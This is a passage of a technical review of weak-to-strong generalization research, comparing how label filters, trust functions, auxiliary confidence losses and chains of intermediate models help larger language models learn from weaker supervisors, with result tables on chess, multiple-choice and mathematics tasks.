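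Researchers can calculate the misfit without true labels, and it gives a testable prediction of the gain. In experiments on synthetic data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, the gain was usually close to the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues also used the result to choose among eight supervisors for each of three molecular datasets, picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. This gave the best student on two datasets, but in both cases the chosen supervisor was also the largest. On the third, the student's error was 5.00 with the chosen supervisor, compared with 4.78 with the largest supervisor and 3.84 with the best one. Always picking the largest supervisor would therefore have done at least as well. The method also requires true labels to measure each supervisor's error.

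The inequality doesn't carry over to the accuracy of yes-or-no answers, where

disagreement = errors corrected + correct answers spoiled

gain = errors corrected − correct answers spoiled

A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of questions could fix the supervisor's errors on 12% and introduce new errors on 3%, gaining 9 points, or do the reverse and lose 9 points. Disagreement therefore sets a maximum gain, whereas in the theorem the misfit sets a minimum. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but had a lower performance gap recovered (PGR).

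Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption about weighted averages and found that, for squared error, a larger student can be more likely to outperform its supervisor. This finding matches the language results better than the chess results. In both theories, the misfit is an average over many examples, so it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

### Which estimates helped larger students more?

The next table compares each method's gain over naive training, in percentage points, using results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues. The gain from training on true labels shows how much room there was to improve.

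| Supervisor → student | Multiple choice: true labels | Trust function | Log-probability, five examples | Agreement | Chess: true labels | Trust function | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → 1B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| OLMo2-1B → 7B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| OLMo2-1B → 13B | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 0.6B | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
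| Qwen3-0.6B → 1.7B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 4B | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 8B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −0.6 |

In multiple choice, the trust function's advantage over naive training grew with student size for OLMo2, from 1.5 to 4.4 to 6.2 points, but not for Qwen3. In all eight pairings of supervisor and student, this advantage was within a point of the gain from using true labels. The gap between naive training and training on true labels therefore predicted the advantage better than student size did.

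Much of the growth for OLMo2 also came from OpenBookQA, one of the datasets with suspected overlap. OpenBookQA accounts for 4.9 points of the largest student's 6.2-point average gain. That student gained only about 1.6 points on average on the other four datasets.

Agreement among supervisors helped larger OLMo2 students more but made the three largest Qwen3 students worse, so its benefit did not vary consistently with student size. In chess, gains didn't grow steadily with size in either family. Log-probability stopped helping at 14 billion parameters while the trust function still added 6 points, which might mean activations are more useful when the gap is large. But this result comes from one pairing, and the trust function's lead over log-probability did not keep growing among the OLMo2 students.

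The auxiliary confidence loss more clearly worked better at a large gap, at least in Burns and colleagues' language tasks. In preference training, by contrast, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised another of the same size than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion parameters. It also reports that larger students gained more, but it compares a 3-billion supervisor and 7-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor and 3-billion student, so the larger gain could have come from the better supervisor.

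### Why a 4% supervisor did about as well as a 19% one

In mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter student with each of three supervisors. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of labels. Supervisor and student accuracies are for the test set of AIME competition problems.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Labels kept | Purity | Naive student | Trust function | True labels | PGR with trust function |
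|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3 | 416 | 68.5 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 543 | 67.6 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 561 | 72.6 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 89 |

The supervisors' accuracy on AIME varied more than fourfold, but the students' accuracy with the trust function varied by only 1.3 points. One reason is that the filter kept labels of similar purity for all three supervisors. The supervisors also labelled problems from Omni-MATH, where their accuracy probably differed less than on AIME. The researchers based the number of labels to keep on how many problems each supervisor had solved, and that number ranged only from 416 to 561.

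The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the naive students were also within 1.2 points of each other. The student scored 18.9% before training, and almost any training raised its score considerably. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a trust function can make up for a supervisor that is very poor at the task itself.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) was highest for the student trained by the least accurate supervisor, although that student had the lowest accuracy of the three. When a student's accuracy barely depends on its supervisor, a worse supervisor raises PGR by lowering the baseline from which the student's gain is measured.

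### Training through intermediate models

If PGR is high for small gaps and low for large ones, several small steps might work better than one large one. Suppose a supervisor scores 20%, and three increasingly large models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each student supervises the next and PGR is 50% at each step, the students score 30%, 45% and 62.5%. If the original supervisor trains the largest model directly and PGR is 20%, that model scores 32%.

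Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping in chess by placing two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. Each model labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next. Bootstrapping raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had with direct training.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences. This fits the results of naive finetuning, because a larger gap had not lowered PGR in those settings, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

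Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined filtering with a chain of models. Starting from Qwen3-0.6B, they used each trained student to label chess puzzles for a larger one. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

| Student | Naive, directly from 0.6B | Naive chain | Trust function, directly from 0.6B | Trust function, directly from 8B | Trust function chain | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
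| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | – | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | – | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

The largest student reached 48.2% with the filtered chain, 44.1% with a single filtered step from the 0.6B supervisor, and 39.1% with the unfiltered chain. Using an 8B supervisor directly gave about half of the filtered chain's 4.1-point gain over the single step. The other half may have come from the training the 8B model received earlier in the chain.

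Without filtering, the chain added only 1.0 point for the largest student, which could be chance variation between training runs. The chain also had less to correct than in Burns and colleagues' experiment, because naive accuracy was still rising with student size.

The filtered chain requires true labels beyond any in its students' training sets. Each trust function takes one model's activations as input, so each new supervisor needs its own function, trained on answers checked against true labels. A chain would therefore be harder to build for a task with few true labels, even with plenty of unlabelled examples.

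### Signals, supervisors and gaps compared

The table below lists the main results with the supervisor's accuracy and the student-to-supervisor size ratio. Outcomes are gains over naive training in percentage points, unless stated otherwise. Tasks, training methods and amounts of data differ between rows, so the gap alone can't explain why one signal did better than another. Filters sometimes produced large gains with very inaccurate supervisors, but a large difference in size did not guarantee a gain.

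| Signal and source | Supervisor's accuracy | Size ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% to 20% by confidence, language and chess (Burns and colleagues) | About 60% | Not reported | Helped |
| Same filter (Burns and colleagues) | About 70% to 80% | Not reported | Stopped helping |
| Log-probability, multiple choice (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 43% and 53% | 1 to 23 | −0.3 to +0.4 |
| Log-probability, chess (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 7% and 29% | 1 to 23 | −0.6 to +9.9 |
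| Stable answers to reworded questions (Guo and Yang) | 6% to 89% | 1 to 2 | +0.6 to +14.5, averaged by dataset |
| Stable answers across samples, mathematics (Shi and colleagues) | 11% to 75% | 9 to 10 | +4.4 to +8.7 at the best cutoff, including the effect of voting |
| Agreement of two supervisors, multiple choice (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 43% and 53% | 1 to 23 | −1.3 to +2.0 |
| Trust function, multiple choice (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 43% and 53% | 1 to 23 | +1.0 to +6.2, with suspected overlap in the data |
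| Trust function, chess (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 7% and 29% | 1 to 23 | +2.7 to +8.4 |
| Trust function, competition mathematics (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 4% to 19% | 1 to 5 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss, language (Burns and colleagues) | Varied by task | Largest gap tested | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss, language (EleutherAI) | Varied by task | 16 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets |
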